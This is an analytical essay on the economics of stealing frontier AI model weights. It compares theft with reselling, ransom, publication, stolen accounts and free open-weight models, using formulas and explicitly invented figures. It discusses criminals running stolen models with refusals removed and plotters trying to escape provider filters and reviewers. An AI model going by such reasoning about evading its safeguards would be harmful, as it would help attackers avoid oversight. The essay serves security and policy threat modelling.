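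### Could a thief rent out a stolen model?

A criminal group with little use for a frontier model itself might still steal the weights to sell access to it. Banerjee argues that this would not be profitable, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. He calls his short post hastily written, but the arithmetic supports his argument.

The thief escapes the cost of training but still has to pay for chips, which cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and keeps its chips busy 60 percent of the time, so that each million tokens costs it $4. A thief with few customers, whose identical chips are busy 15 percent of the time, would pay $16 for the same work, which is more than the provider charges.

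The competition from stolen accounts is worse. A reseller offering a 90 percent discount would charge $1 for those million tokens and can still make a profit, because the account's owner pays for the computing. A criminal who already knows how to break into companies can therefore make money from AI by stealing logins, without stealing a developer's weights.

Banerjee allows an exception for a model not yet on sale that is the best available for its price, but he assumes the developer would then release its best model and win customers back. This assumption fails for a model the developer considers too dangerous to release. Anthropic could not make Mythos 5 available to everyone just to compete with a thief, and criminals would pay for its hacking ability. A thief could offer the model without refusals, which few account sellers could match.

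Such a business would still struggle to last. It would need enough customers to keep its chips in use, and any customer could be a police officer, or an employee of the developer checking the model for a fingerprint. Customers would also have to trust a thief with their prompts, and the breach of WormGPT showed the risk of doing so. Stolen access can also be a better option for criminals. The contractors who used Mythos Preview for two weeks in April 2026 needed only an API key.

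### Selling the weights to a state

Selling the weights to another government for $100 million, Banerjee's figure, would bring in a hundred times the cost of a $1 million theft. But he assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would want the weights, and those countries are also the most able to steal the weights themselves.

A state that can steal model weights itself has less reason to pay a criminal a high price for them. If it could mount an OC4 operation for $10 million with a one in four chance of success, it would expect to spend $40 million for each successful theft. It would have no reason to pay a criminal $100 million unless it thought its own chance was below one in ten or wanted the model urgently. A state with less skilled hackers might pay more, but it would also need the chips to run a frontier model.

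A buyer of stolen weights can test the model by sending it questions before paying, which makes weights easier to sell than most secrets. But the buyer cannot stop the seller from keeping a copy and selling it again, and each further sale makes the theft more likely to become public. A buyer who wanted an advantage over rivals would therefore pay much less than it would for exclusive possession.

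Private sellers supply states with stolen hacking tools, and one recent case gives a rough idea of what they earn. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling its secret exploit components to a Russian broker. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million and his income at about $1.3 million, less than 4 percent of that loss. Williams had legitimate access, so he spent little on the theft. A group that had to break in from outside would need a much higher price, but the state would know that the group had few other buyers.

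### Ransom and publication

A ransom demand suits a criminal group better than running the stolen model, because it needs no chips and can bring in money within weeks. Criminals have already tried it with smaller models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's incident responders worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers had taken proprietary models, code or prompts. Attackers stole a model and drug research from one healthcare company and threatened to publish both. Mitchell describes a similar demand to a company that generates media with AI.

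A ransom could be large enough to tempt a group with a real chance of success. The largest ransom known by 2024 was $75 million, which an unnamed company paid to a group called Dark Angels. If a frontier developer would pay that much, an attempt that cost $1 million would break even with a 1 in 75 chance that the theft worked and the developer paid.

The developer has good reasons to refuse to pay. It can't confirm that the thief has deleted the weights, and criminals have broken promises to delete stolen data before. The American school-software company PowerSchool paid after a breach in December 2024, but months later extortionists used the stolen data to threaten individual school districts. Paying would also attract other thieves, and it might break the law if the group was under government sanctions.

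The threat to publish the weights also weakens with time. Publication hurts the developer most while the model is well ahead of free ones, so the developer might hope to gain by delaying for a few months, until the weights are worth much less. Delay makes less sense if the model has guarded abilities, because publication would give them to everyone at once. In that case the developer's government would probably take part in the decision, and the thieves would face state investigators instead of a victim who wanted to settle quietly.

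Someone could also publish the weights without asking for money. Banerjee mentions activists who believe that all models should be open, but he thinks they are very unlikely to be able to steal a frontier model. The two known leaks, of LLaMA and of Mistral's model, suggest that this possibility deserves more weight than he gives it. Both ended in publication, with no known ransom demand. In each case the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a well-defended network. If a frontier developer keeps its weights in-house, the main risk of this kind is that an employee will publish them.

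There is no public sign that criminals have stolen a frontier model. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group called frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and described attackers going after the software around them instead. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it develops frontier models, but the behaviour it describes makes sense for criminals. One group put malware into widely used programming tools, collected cloud keys from the companies that installed them, and made money through partnerships with extortion groups, which took much less effort than stealing a terabyte of guarded weights would have.

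### Groups that seek mass harm

A group that wants to kill many people, by contrast, needs to succeed only once. It doesn't need customers or a steady income, or to keep operating afterwards, and its members may not care about being identified. A soldier asked ChatGPT about explosives in the days before he blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. Police published his questions a week later, but he had shot himself just before the explosion.

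A group plotting an attack has to fear being stopped beforehand. A provider's filters can block its requests, and an alert reviewer can call the police before the attack. Fraudsters can open a new account after a ban, but plotters may lose everything if one report leads to a search of their homes. Lasting, unobserved use is therefore worth far more to them than to ordinary criminals. Banerjee lists bioterrorism among the possible uses of a stolen model whose safeguards the thief has removed.

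The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a private group with the money and the will to attempt mass killing. It had trained scientists, but its attempts with biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. In March 1995 it killed 13 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, two days before a planned police raid. The prospect of exposure therefore seems to have hastened the attack rather than deterring it.

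If Aum's scientists failed because they lacked knowledge, a capable model without refusals might have supplied some of it. The model would have helped less if they lacked practical laboratory skill or good materials. The Aum case can't show which of these gaps matters more today, and the answer depends on what a given model can teach.

Few violent groups could carry out the theft. Aum had the money for an OC3 operation, but most such groups are poorer and have no experienced hackers. Like any thief, they would also gain only the abilities that free models lack. But they could get a frontier model without stealing it if an activist published one, or if an extortionist carried out a threat to do so.

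## When does a stolen copy beat an account or a free model?

An attacker who wants a capable model can open an account with a provider, run a free open-weight model, or try to steal a better one. An account brings a steady gain until the provider closes it. A theft costs a lot at the start and may fail, and even if it succeeds, the advantage soon starts to shrink. Putting a rough monetary value on each option makes them easier to compare.

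The baseline is the best open-weight model available at the time. Anyone can have it, so we count only what an account or a stolen copy adds. A fraud group might earn its whole income with a free model, but none of that income counts as a gain from an account or a theft, because the group would earn it without either.

### Two formulas

An account is worth

$$T \times (a - h(r + L))$$

Here $T$ is the number of months of use and $a$ is the monthly gain over the free model, after paying the provider. Each month the provider cuts the user off with probability $h$. The user then pays $r$ to replace the account and suffers an exposure loss $L$, so the average net gain is $a - h(r + L)$ per month. The gain $a$ doesn't fade, because an account holder can move to the provider's newer models.

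An attempt to steal the weights is worth

$$p \times b \times \frac{H}{\ln 2} \times \left(1 - 2^{-T/H}\right) - C$$

The attempt costs $C$ whether or not it works, and $p$ is the chance that it does. A successful thief initially gains $b$ a month over the free model. As free models improve, that gain halves every $H$ months, so after $t$ months it is $b \times 2^{-t/H}$. Adding up the gain over $T$ months gives the middle part of the formula. If the thief keeps the copy forever, the total is about $1.44 \times b \times H$. If $H$ is four months, a copy is never worth more than about 5.8 months of its starting gain.

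Both formulas are simplified. The first counts the exposure loss only when the provider cuts the user off. A provider could cause the same loss by quietly passing its logs to an intelligence agency while leaving the account open, so the formula probably overstates the value of accounts. The second assumes that a stolen copy and an open-weight model cost the same to run, so the cost of chips and electricity cancels out.

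### Two invented cases

The figures in this table are inventions, chosen to show how the formulas behave. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Quantity | Criminals | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| $T$, months of use | 6 | 24 |
| $a$, monthly gain from an account | 50 | 2,000 |
| $h$, monthly chance of being cut off | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $r$, cost of replacing the account | 2 | 50 |
| $L$, exposure loss | 10 | 50,000 |
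| $p$, chance that the theft works | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| $b$, starting monthly gain from a stolen copy | 80 | 10,000 |
| $H$, half-life of the head start in months | 4 | 4 |
| $C$, cost of the attempt | 5,000 | 10,000 |

For the criminals, an account is worth $6 \times (50 - 0.5 \times 12) = 264$, or $264,000, over six months. A stolen copy would bring them about $298,000 over the same period if the theft worked. With a 5 percent chance of success, the expected gain is about $15,000, and subtracting the cost leaves an expected loss of about $4,985,000. The account is worth far more to them, even though the provider closes it every second month on average.

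For the intelligence service, an account brings in 2,000 a month but costs an average of 10,010 a month in exposure and replacement, so it loses 192,240 over two years. A successful theft would bring in about 56,806. At a 30 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth 17,042, or about 7,042 after its cost, which is more than either the account or the free model would bring.

With a half-life of two months instead of four, the same theft gives about −1,346, and the service does best with the free model.

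These figures are averages. In any single attempt, the service has a 70% chance of losing $10 million and a 30% chance of ending up almost $47 million ahead. A state can absorb such a loss and try again, but a criminal group that lost its $5 million might not be able to.

### What secrecy and permanence add

The exposure loss appears only in the formula for accounts, so a high loss drives a user towards the other options. With no exposure loss, the service's account would be worth 47,760, almost seven times as much as the theft. The account is worth less than the theft once a cut-off costs more than about $8.5 million in exposure, and less than the free model at just under $10 million.

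The need for privacy is not enough reason to steal a model, because a free model running on the user's own machines is private too. If the stolen model were no better than the free one, $b$ would be zero and the thief would lose $C$, however valuable the secrets were. Theft is worthwhile only if the stolen model's lead over free models is large enough, and lasts long enough, to justify the cost and risk of the attempt.

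Long-term use of a stolen copy is worth surprisingly little. If the copy's value halves every four months, the thief gets half of its total value in the first four months. The next table shows the intelligence service's case with one figure changed at a time.

| Change | Value of the theft |
|---|---|
| None | 7,042 |
| The service uses the copy for 8 months instead of 24 | 2,984 |
| The service uses the copy forever | 7,312 |
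| The half-life is two months | −1,346 |
| The chance of success, or the starting gain, is half as large | −1,479 |
| The attempt costs $1 billion | −982,958 |

Nobody can take back a stolen copy, but keeping it forever instead of for two years adds only $270,000, because most of the money comes in the early months. The exception is a copy that produces something durable, such as a list of unknown software flaws. The value of those flaws should count towards $b$ in the month when the service finds them.

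### Which of these quantities has anyone estimated?

Of the figures assumed here, the half-life of the stolen model's lead has the best evidence behind it, although nobody has published one. Researchers instead measure how far free models lag behind, which Epoch AI puts at four months on average and AISI at four to seven months for hacking. The assumed half-life of four months is generous to the thief, because it leaves half of the lead at the point when, by Epoch's average, free models have caught up.

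By Epoch's scores, the lead of a stolen Gemini 3 Pro would have fallen from 7.0 points to 1.9 in less than five months, a half-life of about 2.4 months. The service in the example breaks even at a half-life of about 2.3 months, so the theft would have been about as likely to lose money as to make it. This estimate is rough because it relies on one model and index points don't measure dollar value.

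The decline in that lead was also closer to linear than exponential. If the gain falls steadily to zero over $D$ months, a copy is worth $b \times D / 2$. The service's theft would then lose 4,000 if free models caught up in four months and gain 500 if they took seven. It would break even at about 6.7 months, and published measurements of the lag fall on both sides of that figure.

Estimates based on how much training a thief gets to skip give longer half-lives. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which the computing used to train frontier models stops growing. Stealing the weights would then be worth the training cost it saves, which has been falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve, a half-life of six months. Counting only better methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a half-life of about eight months. These figures set an upper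 limit on what a copy is worth, because once a free model matches the stolen one, nobody needs to train a replacement, however much that would cost.

Gekker and colleagues write that adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That may be right compared with what the thief's country could build alone, but the measured advantage over models it could download is months. The estimate in years would become more relevant if companies stopped publishing good weights.

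RAND's scale of attackers is the best published guide to the cost of an attempt, but its budgets define classes of attacker, and nobody has shown that stealing weights would cost any of those amounts. The service's $10 million is the scale's limit for a standard state operation. The criminals' $5 million is more than the $1 million RAND allows their class, but even at $1 million the theft would lose 985. If only a billion-dollar operation could succeed, the service would need a starting gain of about $587 million a month to break even at the same odds.

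States may pay less than such figures suggest. They reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them much less than building everything for it would (RAND, 2024).

The 0.3 chance of success is a guess. RAND's experts scored 38 attack techniques from 1 to 5, but each score is for a single technique used against an average technology company with basic security, where success means getting closer to the weights. A whole theft needs several such steps. If it took five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it would succeed about 33 percent of the time, which is close to 0.3. The true figure could be much higher, because an attacker who fails at one step can often try another way, or much lower, because a frontier developer is better defended than an average company.

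History doesn't help much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and nobody knows how many attempts there had been. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. That is one person's opinion, and a spy on the staff may have no access to the weights. If he is right, though, that would be a reason to think a leading intelligence service has a better chance of stealing them than an outside hacker does.

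Epoch puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but doesn't give a dollar value for the starting gain. Banerjee thinks another government might pay $100 million for a copy. If that reflected everything the copy would bring over two years, with the gain halving every four months, the starting gain would be about $17.6 million a month, compared with the invented $10 million. Both figures are guesses, so the comparison shows only that the invented one isn't absurd.

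Criminals sell stolen logins openly, so replacing an account has a market price, although that price leaves out the work lost between accounts. The other figures in the account formula have no published estimates. Nobody can calculate $h$, because providers report how many accounts they ban but can't count the abusers they miss. Only the user knows $L$, and an intelligence service will not publish it.

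### Unreleased models and fixed needs

A thief who takes a model before its release starts with a larger lead, and no account gives access to that model. If the service's starting gain doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, the theft would be worth about 24,084, more than three times as much as before.

The formula may still undervalue an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, perhaps fivefold in Banerjee's example. A country that used it to build better models would keep that benefit after the copy was obsolete, so the copy's half-life would no longer measure the gain. Building them would also take chips, data and skilled researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about stolen research ideas, which are worth little to anyone who cannot act on them.

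Some users need a particular ability and get nothing extra from a model that exceeds it. Their gain stays level until the first free model reaches that ability, $D$ months later, and then drops to zero. If $D$ is less than $T$, the theft is worth $p \times b \times D - C$. With the service's other figures unchanged, the theft gains $8 million if the free model arrives after six months and loses $1 million if it arrives after three. If a free model can already do the job, the service loses its entire $10 million.

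This version fits an attacker who wants a stolen model to find flaws before defenders fix them. It is a poor fit for a group planning a mass killing. Such a group is not earning money each month, it might need the model for only a few weeks, and putting a dollar value on its success makes little sense.

### Discovery, sharing and repeated theft

The formula leaves out what happens if the victim's government finds out. Including that means subtracting $q \times X$, where $q$ is the chance of discovery and $X$ is the cost of sanctions, expulsions and lost cooperation. If discovery cost the service $50 million, as much as an exposed account does in the example, a one-in-seven chance of discovery would wipe out its profit. Failed attempts can be discovered too, so the service runs this risk even when it gets nothing. Banerjee mentions the diplomatic cost but doesn't estimate it, and neither does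 anyone else.

Sharing the copy among agencies spreads the cost of the theft. If three agencies each had the same starting gain, the theft would be worth about 41,125, and with two agencies it would be worthwhile even at a half-life of two months (7,308). Each new agency also adds people who might reveal the theft. If admitting one raised the chance of discovery by ten percentage points, its gain would outweigh the added risk as long as discovery cost less than about $170 million. Agencies that work on the same targets would gain less, because the second would often learn what the first already knew. An agency might also prefer not to share.

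Repeated theft changes the result more than anything else except cost. If the service kept its access to the developer's network and could take a new model every four months at no extra cost, the theft would be worth about 41,937, because the service would always have a fairly recent model. Banerjee is unsure how likely this is. Developers might tighten security so much after one theft that attackers have only "one chance", but he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard.

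He also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some of those secrets more valuable than any single model, since a better training method can improve several generations of models. A theft that looks unprofitable for the weights alone could therefore be worthwhile when the secrets are included.

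### Cheaper attacks and unequal running costs

AI tools could lower the cost of a theft. At a half-life of two months, the theft pays off for the service only if an attempt costs less than about $8.7 million. If AI tools cut the cost by a fifth, to $8 million, the theft would be worth $654,000 instead of losing $1,346,000. AI has already made hacking cheaper in some areas. Epoch AI, for example, got working Firefox attacks from a free model for about $1,000 each. But those attacks exploited flaws whose fixes were already public, which is much easier than getting through a frontier developer's defences.

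Defenders can use the same tools. If better defences also cut the chance of success from 30 to 25 percent, the cheaper theft would lose 788.

Lower costs barely help the criminals, because even a free theft attempt would be worth only 15 to them, compared with 264 for the account. If an attempt cost RAND's $1 million, they would need a starting gain of about $6.8 million a month for theft to be worth more than the account. A leading extortion group might earn that much in a good month, but all of it would have to come from using the model.

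The assumption most likely to favour the thief is that a stolen model costs the same to run as a free one. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with the free GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, which include the seller's profit, so a thief's costs would differ, but frontier models are probably still more expensive to run. Epoch has found that models small enough for a home computer match frontier performance within a year or less, whereas the stolen model would still need a server.

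If running the stolen copy cost the service $500,000 a month more than running a free model, the service would be better off giving up the copy after about 17 months. The theft would then be worth about 3,853 instead of 7,042.

A related change would hurt small groups more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a future in which models get their ability mainly from heavy computation each time someone uses them. A thief who wanted to use such a model as widely as people use today's leading ones would spend far more on running it than the developer spent on training it. Open-weight models would also become more expensive to run, so the comparison between stolen and open-weight models might not change much. But a criminal group without many chips would get little out of either.
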